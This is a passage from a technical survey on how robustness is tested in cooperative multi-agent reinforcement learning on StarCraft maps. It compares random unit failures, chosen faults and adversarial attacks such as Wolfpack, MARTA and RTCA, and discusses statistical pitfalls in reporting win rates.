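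The choice of maps can change which method looks better. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reanalysed the original SMAC results, which Samvelyan and colleagues had published for each run. Across all 14 maps, QMIX performed better than VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' scores. They then picked six of the maps, two from each level of difficulty, a selection typical of published papers. On those six, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

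### Reporting the best checkpoint

Mguni and colleagues test a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, every 10,000 training steps in at least 100 battles. They report the checkpoint with the highest average reward under the fault. Because the scores are noisy, the highest one tends to be partly due to luck.

If a policy's true win rate is 50% at each of 31 checkpoints and each checkpoint fights 100 fresh battles, each score has a standard error of 5 points. The best of the 31 scores will average about 60%, even though the policy hasn't improved. Reporting the best score favors methods whose performance swings widely during training, so the comparison is unfair even if every method is scored this way. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the typical standard deviation over a run's last 20 checkpoints was between 5.1 and 21.0 points for some methods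 and at most 0.6 points for another.

Testing the chosen checkpoint again removes the bias. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) does this on one benchmark, using the regular tests only to choose a checkpoint and then reporting a separate evaluation on the complete test set. On another benchmark, it reports the highest success rate over 31 checkpoints, each measured on 128 test tasks. For a robustness test, a researcher could choose the checkpoint by its nominal win rate and introduce the fault only in the final evaluation. Averaging the last few checkpoints also avoids picking one that scored well by chance. Mguni and colleagues average the last five in their summary table.

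### Better practice

Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many left out how often they tested their policies or how many battles they used. Reported win rates for QMIX on the same map varied widely, even between papers that described the same game version, training time and evaluation details. Researchers should therefore compare a new method with a baseline they trained and tested themselves, not with a figure copied from elsewhere.

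Their recommendations draw on earlier work on single agents by Agarwal and colleagues. One is to report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores and averages the rest, making it less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean. But the worst runs may matter most for robustness, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends also reporting worst cases when safety is at stake.

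Kim and colleagues apply much of this guidance. They train each method eight times on each of five maps and score every run by its final win rate. To compare LEICA with another method, they take the difference in average win rate on each map and average the five differences, so every map counts equally. They supplement this average with three other calculations.

The first method, a cluster bootstrap, estimates how much the difference in win rates would vary if the study were repeated. It draws five maps at random from the original five, allowing repeats, then draws runs within each map in the same way, and recomputes the difference. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method draws maps first because runs on the same map tend to have similar results, and treating all 40 runs as unrelated would make the interval too narrow. The interval is still rough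 because there are only five maps.

The second is the probability of improvement, the chance that a randomly chosen LEICA run beats a randomly chosen run of the other method on the same map. If $x_{mi}$ and $y_{mj}$ are the final win rates of the two methods on map $m$, then

$$\mathrm{PoI} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\left(\mathbf 1[x_{mi}>y_{mj}] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[x_{mi}=y_{mj}]\right).$$

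The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 means that neither method tends to win.

The third, a permutation test, shuffles the method labels among the 16 runs on each map and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. If this rarely happens, the difference is unlikely to be luck in training. Comparing LEICA with several other methods makes it more likely that some difference will look significant by chance, so Kim and colleagues also apply the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

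The number of runs limits how small a p-value such a test can produce. With three runs per method on a single map, there are only 20 ways to assign the method labels to the runs, so a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10, however large the gap in win rates. With five runs per method, the minimum is 0.008.

These calculations can support different conclusions. With the largest set of enemy strategies, LEICA's win rate against new ones is 9.2 points higher than SHAQ's. The permutation test gives a corrected p-value of 0.029, but the bootstrap interval runs from −10.4 to 31.9 and the probability of improvement is only 0.51. The permutation test keeps the five maps fixed, so it supports a difference in average win rate on those maps. The bootstrap also varies the maps, and its interval includes zero, so the advantage might not hold on other maps. The probability of improvement is near one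 half, which suggests that LEICA's win rate is much higher than SHAQ's on some maps and lower on others.

Kim and colleagues don't pair runs that share a seed number, because the same seed doesn't make two methods' training runs comparable. However, a single policy's nominal and perturbed win rates can be paired, so a robustness test can calculate the drop for each training run before averaging. The individual drops show whether every policy gets worse or only a few collapse. Calculating them requires results for each run, but Lee and colleagues report means and standard deviations instead.

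## The case for disabling units at random

A robot or drone usually breaks down for reasons unrelated to how much its team needs it. On one view, a robustness test should therefore disable a unit at random and check whether the others can still win. Zhao and colleagues made this case in 2022, arguing that simulators assume every agent always works, although hardware and software failures are inevitable in practice, and that agents trained without crashes learn to cooperate only when nothing crashes. Mguni and colleagues, who prefer to select faults rather than draw them at random, agree that malfunctions are critical in practice and say that existing theory has underexplored them.

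Groups of autonomous vehicles already fail without anyone attacking them. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another boat hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters reported the crash that August and cited a source who blamed software failures and human error. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a light show in Orlando in December 2024 at which several drones lost control and fell, and one seriously injured a child. Neither account describes vehicles that learned to work together by reinforcement learning, so the incidents are evidence that such failures happen, but they don't show how a learned team would cope.

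Random disabling also needs fewer assumptions than an attack. FGSM, for example, requires access to the agents' networks and a limit on how far the attacker can shift each input value. Random disabling requires design choices too, but records of how real equipment breaks can guide them.

Another advantage is that the results can be turned into a forecast. Suppose that each of $n$ units fails for the whole battle with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. If $\ell$ units fail, every group of $\ell$ units is equally likely to be the one that failed, which is how Dis-$\ell$ chooses them. Writing $W_\ell$ for the win rate with $\ell$ units disabled, the expected win rate is

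$$W(\alpha)=\sum_{\ell=0}^{n}\binom{n}{\ell}\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\,W_\ell .$$

On MMM, which has ten allied units, suppose each unit has a 5% chance of failing and three or more failures count as a defeat. Lee and colleagues' results then give an expected win rate of about 75% for QMIX and 93% for IBAL, although the two methods' nominal win rates are only about one point apart. A similar forecast for an adversarial attack would require knowing how often attackers strike and how good they are. The forecast for random failures assumes that units fail independently, but the Orlando drones came down together. If one software fault can stop several units at once, the formula will understate the risk.

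### Evidence from 2019 to 2024

Early work on fault tolerance was motivated by real breakdowns but did not test them. *Attention-based Fault-tolerant Approach for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2019) begins with a group of drones searching damaged buildings after an earthquake, where harsh conditions might make some of them fail. In the paper's experiments, every agent keeps working, but some receive wrong information about where their targets are.

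Zhao and colleagues, who believed they were the first to study crashed agents in this field, start with a simple example. Two agents on a 10-by-10 grid have 20 steps to touch two buttons. Each agent sees only its own position, so it can't tell whether its partner is working. After ordinary QMIX training, each agent goes straight to the nearer button. If one agent crashes and stands still, the other touches the nearer button and then wanders until time runs out. An agent trained with crashes touches the nearer button and then goes on to the other.

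This is a very clear case of brittle coordination. A single agent has enough time to touch both buttons, so the task remains solvable after the crash. The agent doesn't need to detect the crash, only to make a habit of checking the other button. This habit does no harm when the partner works, because the game ends before the agent would check.

Zhao and colleagues' StarCraft results are less clear-cut. They add a "coach", an algorithm that sets the crash rate during training. It raises the rate when the team performs above a threshold and lowers it otherwise. They trained each method for two million steps with five seeds. The table gives win rates when each unit has a 1% or 10% chance of acting randomly for the whole battle.

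| Map | Allies against enemies | QMIX, 1% | Coached, 1% | QMIX, 10% | Coached, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 67.0% | 88.6% | 56.9% | 79.2% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s5z | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 85.3% | 88.0% | 43.6% | 51.7% |
| 8m_vs_5z | 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 94.1% | 94.2% | 71.6% | 81.1% |
| 8s_vs_3s5z | 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 88.6% | 93.9% | 68.6% | 71.3% |

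The coached team has the higher win rate throughout, but that doesn't always mean it handles crashes better. On 3s_vs_5z it leads by 22 points even at the 1% crash rate, where 97% of battles have no crash at all, so most of that lead must come from better play in general. Raising the crash rate to 10% lowers QMIX's win rate by about ten points and the coached team's by about nine.

The best evidence comes from 8m_vs_5z, where QMIX and the coached team have level win rates at the 1% crash rate, but the coached team leads by almost ten percentage points at 10%. If both win about 95% of battles without a crash, QMIX must win roughly 54% of battles with one, and the coached team about 70%. Zhao and colleagues designed this map and 8s_vs_3s5z so that losing a unit would not change the difficulty much, so poor teamwork is a more plausible explanation for QMIX's losses.

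Adding crashes to training does not always help. On 8m_vs_5z, training with a fixed crash rate of 1% gave a lower win rate than ordinary QMIX at every crash rate tested. At the 10% crash rate, for example, the win rates were 65.6% and 71.6%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that on easy maps, rare crashes mostly add noise to learning.

They also offer a reason why ordinary training leaves these weaknesses in place. On 8s_vs_3s5z, QMIX's Stalkers learn to attack continuously, which is enough to win when all eight are working. The coached Stalkers split up, and some lead the Zealots around while the rest kill the enemy Stalkers. Once a simple strategy wins, the units earn little extra reward for learning one that would also work with fewer units. The explanation is plausible, but at the 10% crash rate coaching helped less on this map than on any other, with a gain of 2.7 points and a standard deviation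 of 12.2 points between the coached runs.

A failure can be just as damaging outside StarCraft. In *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024) trained three agents to catch a fleeing target using MADDPG, another method in which agents train together but act separately. The team's completion rate fell from 0.872 to 0.382 when one particular agent failed at step 5. In one illustrated episode, the two remaining agents get close to the target, then wander in place while it escapes. Some of the drop was probably unavoidable, because two pursuers are weaker than three.

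Shi and colleagues then built AACFT, a method for handling such failures. It trains the team with failures and puts a marker in the agents' inputs when a teammate has failed. An attention mechanism adjusts how much weight the networks give the failed agent. In tests of 2,000 episodes for each failure time, AACFT completed 78.9% of episodes when the failure came at step 5, 84.6% when it came at step 25, and 84.1% with no failure. The marker gives its agents an advantage over those in SMAC, whose observations don't identify disabled units.

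M3DDPG, a method built for adversarial robustness, prepares each agent for harmful changes in the others' behaviour. It did worse than AACFT in all three scenarios where the two were compared, although they performed similarly when no agent failed. The comparison rests on four training runs per method, and AACFT was designed for exactly these faults. Even so, preparing for hostile behaviour did not solve the problem of a teammate that stops acting.

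Studies with a more applied focus have since used random failures too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026), for example, simulates a team of data-collecting drones in which each working drone may fail at any step.

### Nine training methods with units disabled

Lee and colleagues ran the largest comparison, testing nine training methods, all built on QMIX, on six SMAC maps. Five of the maps were described earlier, and the sixth is 3s_vs_3z, where three Stalkers fight three Zealots. Every method started with a QMIX model already trained for one million steps and trained it for ten million more.

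One of the nine methods is QMIX without any defence. A second adds random observation noise to training, a third adds random forced actions, and a fourth trains under FGSM. ATLA trains against an attacker that learns which observation noise does the most harm. ERNIE discourages policies whose choices change sharply when an observation changes slightly. ROMANCE trains against a varied population of attackers that force bad actions, WALL trains against the Wolfpack attack, and the ninth method is IBAL.

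The next table shows the win rates on every map with one unit disabled, and on the two maps where Lee and colleagues report results with two units disabled. For each test, the "best earlier method" is whichever of the other eight methods won most often.

| Map | Units disabled | Nominal win rates of all nine | QMIX | Best earlier method | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 | 94.7–98.6% | 0% | 3.1% (ERNIE) | 25.0% |
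| 3s_vs_3z | 1 | 97.5–99.5% | 5.2% | 55.4% (ROMANCE) | 93.5% |
| 2s3z | 1 | 96.1–99.5% | 0% | 8.3% (ROMANCE) | 81.7% |
| 8m | 1 | 92.7–99.3% | 13.3% | 25.4% (WALL) | 87.0% |
| 1c3s5z | 1 | 94.8–99.1% | 80.8% | 87.6% (ERNIE) | 99.0% |
| MMM | 1 | 94.8–99.7% | 51.0% | 81.2% (random forced actions) | 92.7% |
| 1c3s5z | 2 | 94.8–99.1% | 35.4% | 50.0% (WALL) | 71.0% |
| MMM | 2 | 94.8–99.7% | 1.0% | 27.1% (WALL) | 58.1% |

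Without a perturbation, the nine methods' win rates are within seven points of each other on every map. Disabling one unit widens the gap between the best and worst to more than 80 points on three of the six maps. Nominal win rates are therefore almost no help in choosing a team that can survive a breakdown.

None of the earlier defences consistently comes second. ERNIE does on 1c3s5z with one unit disabled, but with two disabled it wins 29.5% of battles, less than QMIX with no defence. On MMM, QMIX wins half its battles with one unit disabled but loses almost all of them with two.

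IBAL's 99.0% win rate on 1c3s5z is notable because its team has only one Colossus, which is disabled at random in about one battle in nine. Even if all of IBAL's defeats came in those battles, it would still have won about nine in ten of them. IBAL also leads in most of the tests with reduced starting health. It does badly on 3m, where disabling one marine leaves two against three.

### What noise tests miss

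On 2s3z, tests with noise did not pick out the same weak teams as disabling a unit did, so disabling a unit adds information. The random test in the table combines observation noise with random forced actions.

| Training method | Random test | FGSM | Wolfpack | IBAL's attack | One unit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 75.0% | 58.3% | 39.2% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Trained under FGSM | 85.7% | 95.7% | 61.4% | 6.2% | 1.0% |
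| WALL | 91.7% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| IBAL | 93.3% | 89.8% | 83.4% | 78.7% | 81.7% |

WALL and IBAL are about equally robust under the random test, FGSM and Wolfpack, but they are 74 points apart when one unit is disabled. Training under FGSM nearly eliminates the harm from FGSM but barely helps when a unit stops working.

IBAL's attack also exposes these weaknesses, but disabling units at random is much simpler because it doesn't require estimating how much the agents influence one another. The two tests can give very different results. On 1c3s5z, QMIX wins 18.8% of battles under IBAL's attack and 80.8% with a unit disabled.

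### Does the test favour IBAL?

Adversarial tests tend to favour whichever method trained against the same attack. Under FGSM, the team trained with FGSM has the highest win rate on five of the six maps. WALL is best under Wolfpack on four maps, and IBAL is best under its own attack on all six. A researcher who chooses the attack therefore has some influence over which method ranks first. Testing with Dis-1 appears neutral because none of the nine methods trained with it.

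How neutral it is depends on what IBAL's training involves. At the start of each training battle, the algorithm randomly splits the team into two groups and blocks each group's view of the other. The smaller group has at most one member on 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, and at most four on the larger maps. It can also be empty, which makes the battle a normal one. During the battle, the algorithm sometimes replaces the smaller group's actions with those that reveal least about what the other group is doing. In the examples Lee and colleagues show, this usually means retreating. When the team wins at least 80% of its battles, the algorithm disrupts actions more often. Leaving out either the blocked sight or the disrupted actions caused a substantial drop on 8m with one marine disabled. IBAL's training takes about 18% longer than QMIX's, whereas ATLA, ROMANCE and WALL take more than twice as long as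 QMIX.

On the three smaller maps, this comes close to training with a disabled unit. In half of the battles, the smaller group has one member, and the minimum rate of disruption there is 100%, so that agent never carries out its own choice. Its teammates fight the whole battle with a randomly chosen member that they can't see and that contributes little. No other method in the comparison gives teams this practice. Training with random forced actions, for instance, picks a new agent each time, so no agent is disabled for long.

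Dis-1 is therefore less neutral than it seems, especially as Lee and colleagues also used it to choose some of IBAL's settings. The results are better evidence that IBAL's training suits this kind of failure than that IBAL is more robust in general. This doesn't make the win rates wrong, and practising for breakdowns is a sensible way to prepare for them, but a test designed by people with no method of their own to promote would be more conclusive.

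### How the remaining units fight

Lee and colleagues also examine how IBAL's teams win after a failure. In a battle on 8m with one marine disabled, the weakened marines have fallen back by step 10, and a healthier one is holding the front. By step 20, the remaining marines are all shooting at the same enemy, and they win. In a battle on MMM, the disabled unit is the Medivac, so the team has no healing. The weaker units again retreat while the healthier ones stay in front, and the team concentrates its fire, sometimes on the enemy's Medivac, which removes the enemy's healing advantage.

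Lee and colleagues interpret this as the team reorganising around the missing member. But they selected these battles, and they don't report how often the pattern appears or show what QMIX's marines do in the same situation. Protecting weak units and concentrating fire are also good tactics in any StarCraft battle, so IBAL's team may fight this way whether or not a unit has failed. In that case, it would be winning through better general tactics, not by adapting to the failure.

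A researcher could easily measure adaptation by recording, in every test battle, what share of shots go to the most targeted enemy and how healthy the front units are compared with the rest. If these measurements change more for IBAL than for QMIX when a unit is disabled, and change most in the battles that IBAL wins, then reorganisation is a good explanation. If they stay the same, IBAL's teams have learned a style of play that happens to work even without one unit, like the grid-world agent that always checks the second button. Either kind of team would suit someone who only needs it to keep working after a breakdown.

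## The case for choosing which unit fails and when

When testers disable units at random, they often pick ones the team can easily spare. Critics think this understates the danger, because the harm depends on which unit fails and when. Zhou and Liu, in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), argue that testers cannot cover every possible perturbation and should therefore generate the ones that damage teamwork most.

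### Win rates without the healer

Dis-1 disables each of the $n$ units equally often, so its win rate $\bar W$ is the average of $n$ separate win rates. If $W_k$ is the win rate when unit $k$ fails, then

$$\bar W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}W_k,\qquad W_k\ \ge\ n\bar W-(n-1).$$

The inequality holds because the team can't win more than 100% of the battles in which some other unit fails.

On MMM, IBAL wins 92.7% of battles with a randomly chosen one of its ten units disabled. One of the ten is a healer, the Medivac, which is the disabled unit in 10% of battles. If IBAL wins every battle in which another unit fails, its win rate without the Medivac is $(0.927-0.9)/0.1=0.27$, so the 92.7% average could include a win rate as low as 27% without the healer.

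This is the extreme case, since it assumes the team wins every battle in which another unit fails. If the team wins 98% of those battles, its win rate without the Medivac is 45%, and if it wins 95% of them, that rate is 72%. The same average could also come from a team that copes equally well with the loss of any unit.

The same calculation applies to the single Colossus on 1c3s5z, which is one of nine units.

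| Map and unit | Training method | Win rate with a random unit disabled | Lowest possible win rate without this unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM, Medivac | IBAL | 92.7% | 27% |
| MMM, Medivac | Random forced actions | 81.2% | 0% |
| MMM, Medivac | QMIX | 51.0% | 0% |
| 1c3s5z, Colossus | IBAL | 99.0% | 91% |
| 1c3s5z, Colossus | ERNIE | 87.6% | 0% |
| 1c3s5z, Colossus | QMIX | 80.8% | 0% |

On 1c3s5z, IBAL's team can clearly win without its Colossus, but QMIX's team could be losing every battle in which its Colossus is disabled, which would account for 11 of the 19 points by which QMIX falls short of 100%. The average win rate guarantees that a team can win whichever one of its $n$ units is disabled only if the average exceeds $(n-1)/n$. That threshold is 90% on MMM and 89% on 1c3s5z, and none of the eight methods compared with IBAL reaches it on either map.

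Even IBAL's guarantee on MMM is fragile. In a separate comparison of ways to mask observations during training, Lee and colleagues report that IBAL won 88.7% of games on the same map with one unit disabled. The standard deviation is 7.23 points, so this result doesn't conflict with the earlier one, but at 88.7% the lower bound on the win rate with the healer disabled drops to zero.

Researchers should therefore break their results down by unit, and they need new battles to do so because the existing ones include too few failures of each unit. If the 92.7% comes from 96 battles, as its value suggests, the team lost seven, and the Medivac was the disabled unit in about ten. All seven defeats could be among those ten battles, but ten battles give only a very rough estimate of the win rate without the Medivac. Disabling each unit in 100 battles would keep the standard error at or below five percentage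 points and would require 1,000 battles per policy on MMM.

If every unit is equally likely to fail, the average win rate is still the right forecast. But the units a team uses most heavily may also fail most often. Suppose the Medivac fails five times as often as any other unit. A team that wins 27% of battles without it and 100% when any other unit fails would then win only 74% of battles with one failure, while a team that wins 92.7% whichever unit fails would be unaffected. If win rates are reported separately for each failed unit, users can apply their own failure rates and see where a spare unit or extra training would help most.

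### How MARTA chooses faults

Mguni and colleagues' method, MARTA (Multi-Agent Robust Training Algorithm), chooses faults during training. It adds a learning agent called the Switcher, which decides when a fault happens and which agent it affects. Each step of a training battle for a team of $N$ agents works as follows.

1. The agents choose their actions as usual, and a fault policy proposes a faulty action for each of them.
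2. The Switcher picks a number from 0 to $N$. Zero means no fault, and any other number means that the agent with that number fails.
3. If agent $i$ fails, the game receives the faulty action for agent $i$ and the normal actions of its teammates.
4. The team earns its usual reward $r$. The Switcher earns $-r$, and pays a cost $c$ if it caused a fault.
5. The team and the Switcher learn from the result, as does the fault policy if it is one that learns.

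The fault policy either acts at random or picks harmful actions. Without the cost, the Switcher could profitably cause a fault at every step. With it, the Switcher does best to cause one only when

$$V_{\text{normal}}(s)-V_{\text{fault}}(s)>c,$$

where the two terms are the team's expected future reward from state $s$ without and with the fault. A higher cost limits faults to the moments when they matter most. Because a suitable cost is hard to choose, Mguni and colleagues also offer a version with a fixed budget of faults for the whole of training, in which the Switcher can see how many it has left.

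In a traffic simulation where cars must cross intersections without colliding, the Switcher concentrated its faults at the intersections and at the entry and exit points. A stalled car is most likely to cause a collision in those places, so the Switcher seems to have learned to time its faults sensibly.

After training, the team acts without the Switcher and is tested on random faults at three levels of difficulty. At Level 1, the same agent is always at risk and fails with a set probability at each step. At Level 2, the agent at risk is redrawn at random at each step. At both levels, the faults follow the same pattern in testing as in training. At Level 3, the pattern changes between the two, and several agents can fail at once. MARTA's results therefore show whether practice with chosen faults prepares a team for random ones, but not how the team would do if someone chose the faults during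 the test.

Mguni and colleagues tested MARTA on maps from SMACv2, the successor to SMAC. The table gives the average reward per battle for QMIX with and without MARTA at Level 2, where one agent fails at each step with a probability of 0.2. The 95% intervals account for the use of only three seeds.

| Map | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | Reported gain | Difference and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
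| 3m | 1.14 | 2.45 | 114.9% | 1.31 ± 1.1 |
| 8m | 4.18 | 4.57 | 9.3% | 0.39 ± 0.9 |

The gain on 3m is probably real, although both rewards are low. The gain on 8m could easily be due to chance. These figures are averages over the last five checkpoints, not results from the best one.

The most direct evidence for choosing faults comes from a game in which several agents chase a target. Mguni and colleagues replaced the learned Switcher with a random trigger that was equally likely to hit any agent, and the team did much worse. This supports the view that teams learn more from chosen faults than from random ones. However, the comparison isolates the effect of choosing the agent and moment only if both versions caused faults equally often, and the game is quite different from a StarCraft battle.

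On 3m, Mguni and colleagues also measured how often units concentrated their fire, and a similar measurement could help explain IBAL's results. They compared MARTA with EIR, a method that prepares agents for teammates that may turn hostile. The two did about equally well when the same unit was always at risk. When any unit could fail at any step, MARTA's units concentrated their fire more often than EIR's.

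### Searching for the most harmful failure

Other researchers choose faults during the test itself. In an early example, *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) took control of one Stalker on 2s3z and ran 500 battles for each way of choosing its actions. The QMIX team normally won 99.8% of its battles. It won 3.4% when the Stalker acted at random, 1.0% when the Stalker took the action that its own network scored lowest, and none when the Stalker followed a policy trained to minimise the team's reward. Under this policy, the Stalker hid until its team was almost beaten and then walked towards the enemy, sometimes luring teammates along.

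Random actions already made the team lose almost every battle, so choosing the actions could lower the win rate by only a few more points. But the trained policy lowered the average reward from 20 to 9.4, compared with 11.1 for random actions.

Shorter interference leaves an attacker more choice about which unit to disrupt and when. ROMANCE, one of the defences in the comparison with IBAL, trains a team against attackers that can force only a limited number of actions per battle. In *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (2023), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues let each attacker learn which unit to strike and when, and that unit must then take its lowest-scoring action. An evolutionary procedure favours attackers that do the most harm and avoids keeping several that behave alike. On MMM, their QMIX team won 95.8% of battles without an attack,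 70.0% under random attacks and 37.9% under evolved attackers it had never met.

RTCA, Zhou and Liu's method, searches at each step for the agent whose actions matter most. It starts with 400 candidate attacks, each specifying a victim and an action, then repeatedly recombines them and keeps the ones with the lowest estimated reward for the team. Finally, it shifts each number in the victim's observation by up to 0.1 to push the victim towards the chosen action. The victim can change at every step and is never disabled.

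On 3s5z, where each side has three Stalkers and five Zealots, this reduced QMIX's win rate from 90% to 32% with one victim at a time. Four rival attacks on random victims left it at 61% or more. The rivals also differ from RTCA in how they mislead their victims, so the choice of victim explains only part of the gap. On 8m, one rival did slightly more harm than RTCA, leaving a win rate of 77% compared with RTCA's 84%, although the difference amounts to about two battles. Zhou and Liu point out that the marines on 8m all do the same job, so a random choice may well hit an important one. The choice of victim should matter more in mixed teams, as the Medivac example also suggests.

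The Wolfpack attack also strikes the agents that come to help the first victim. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) pick that victim at random and force it to take the action with the lowest estimated value for the team. For the next three steps, they do the same to the teammates whose policies would change most in response. A learned model of the game predicts how much each attack would harm the team, so that the attack can begin at a damaging moment. On average across six maps, QMIX won 78.6% of battles under random attacks and 39.4% under Wolfpack. Wolfpack did less harm when the same number of attacks came at random moments, which is good evidence that timing matters.

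WALL, the defence trained against Wolfpack, won 93.4% of battles under that attack. Training made teams more robust when the first victim was chosen at random than when it was the agent whose disruption would harm the team most. Lee, Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of situations that a random choice creates.

### What worst-case tests can get wrong

A search may miss the true worst case, so a high win rate can mean either that the team is robust or that the search was weak. In one of Zhou and Liu's tests on 3s5z, a team trained with VDN won 42% of battles when RTCA used VDN's own estimate of the team's reward, but only 6% when RTCA used an estimate trained separately for the attack. More computing power may also improve the search. QMIX's win rate on this map was 39% with 10 candidates, 32% with 400 and 29% with 1,000, though each test had only 32 battles, so these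 differences could be due to chance.

The number of forced actions also makes a large difference. Against Yuan and colleagues' evolved attackers on 2s3z, QMIX won 59.2% of battles with six forced actions per battle, 26.7% with eight and 12.2% with ten.

Results for the same attack can also vary widely between papers. Yuan and colleagues tested QMIX under random attacks and evolved attackers on six maps, as did Lee, Hwang and colleagues on the same six. The table shows three of these maps.

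| Map | Random attacks, Yuan and colleagues | Random attacks, Lee, Hwang and colleagues | Evolved attackers, Yuan and colleagues | Evolved attackers, Lee, Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_3z | 87.0% | 91.4% | 30.9% | 72.4% |
| 8m | 66.2% | 69.0% | 42.7% | 71.2% |
| MMM | 70.0% | 66.4% | 37.9% | 70.6% |

The two papers' results for random attacks agree to within ten points on five of the six maps and differ by 28 points on 1c3s5z. Their results for evolved attackers differ by 27 to 48 points on every map. In the later paper, evolved attackers do no more harm than random attacks on 8m and MMM. The two papers may have used different training or attack settings, but they give very different impressions of how fragile QMIX is.

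No single search method is reliably the strongest. Wolfpack does far more harm than evolved attackers on 8m and MMM, but evolved attackers do more harm on 3s_vs_3z, where QMIX wins 72.4% of battles under them and 84.4% under Wolfpack.

Worst-case tests may also involve failures that would never happen. RTCA moves from victim to victim at every step, guided by the full state of the battle, and ordinary hardware faults don't do this. Mguni and colleagues similarly distinguish hostile teammates, who may deliberately mislead the others, from equipment faults, which have no strategy but can still be catastrophic. The objection is much weaker when the tester chooses only which unit fails, because a Medivac can break down at the start of a battle without anyone planning it.

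A clever attack can do less damage than a simple breakdown. In the IBAL comparison, QMIX won 39.2% of battles on 2s3z under Wolfpack but none with a randomly chosen unit standing idle. Wolfpack lasts only a few steps at a time, whereas the idle unit is out of action for much longer. A "worst case" result therefore means little unless the tester states which faults the search could choose from and how long they could last.

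The last concern is that a team that always prepares for the worst may play too timidly when nothing is wrong. Yuan and colleagues tested RARL, which trains a team against a single attacker that keeps learning to do more harm. Without any attack, RARL won fewer battles than QMIX on five of the six maps, including 76.9% against 88.8% on 1c3s5z. Yuan and colleagues blame the focus on the worst case, but RARL's results vary a lot between training runs, so some of its teams may have learned badly. The loss is avoidable, since WALL won 99.4% of battles on average without an attack, slightly more than QMIX's 98.7%. The risk is greatest when researchers choose a team by its worst-case result alone, because they may then pick a timid team over one that wins more often in normal battles.

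### Reporting the mean, each unit and the worst case

These objections are reasons not to rely on a worst-case result alone, but they don't justify reporting only an average. Researchers can report the mean, the win rate for each failing unit and the worst case they found, next to the nominal win rate.

For permanent breakdowns of a single unit, one set of tests can measure both the average and the worst-case win rate, without a learned attacker. On MMM, a tester could disable each of the ten units at each of four starting times. At 100 battles per combination, that takes 4,000 battles per policy. The tester can then average the 40 win rates, weighting them by real failure rates where those are available. The lowest of the 40 is the worst case among the failures tested. Testing two simultaneous failures would add 45 pairs of units for each starting time, which is still manageable.

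With more failures, or with faulty units that can take any action, there are too many combinations to try them all. A learned search then becomes useful. Its result should come with the number of faults it could cause, what it could observe and how much computation it used. Running several different searches and reporting the lowest win rate reduces the risk that one weak search makes a team look robust.

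The lowest of many measured win rates tends to fall below the true rate because it is partly the result of bad luck. Picking the best of many checkpoints creates the same bias in the other direction. Suppose a team's true win rate is 90% whichever of ten units fails. With 100 battles per unit, the lowest of the ten results will average about 85%, and the tester may conclude that the team depends on that unit more than on the others, when it doesn't. Retesting that unit with fresh battles removes the bias.

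## The case for testing on many team sizes and line-ups

When one of eight marines drops out, the remaining seven are a different team with its own best way to fight. On a third view, a robustness test should therefore measure how well a policy plays across many team sizes and line-ups, including but not limited to the loss of one unit. On MMM, for example, the team of one Medivac, two Marauders and seven Marines has 46 possible smaller line-ups. Dis-1 covers three of these and Dis-2 another five, so a team could do well on both tests and still fail on the other 38.

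Testing all 46 line-ups with 100 battles each would take 4,600 battles per policy. If the missing units never enter the battle, the tester doesn't have to decide what a faulty unit does. The tester can also keep some line-ups out of training. This makes it harder for a training method to resemble the test the way IBAL's resembles Dis-1.

Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave an early formal statement of this aim. They describe each agent by its capabilities, such as speed or accuracy, and a team $\mathcal T$ by the capabilities of all its members. They then look for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward $V^\pi_{\mathcal T}$ on average over a distribution $\mathcal M$ of teams:

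$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal T\sim\mathcal M}\left[V^{\pi}_{\mathcal T}\right].$$

They also prove a limit on how much the best attainable reward can change when agent $n$ leaves:

$$\left|V^*_{-n}-V^*\right|\ \le\ C\,a_n\left\lVert \bar c_{-n}-c_n\right\rVert_\infty .$$

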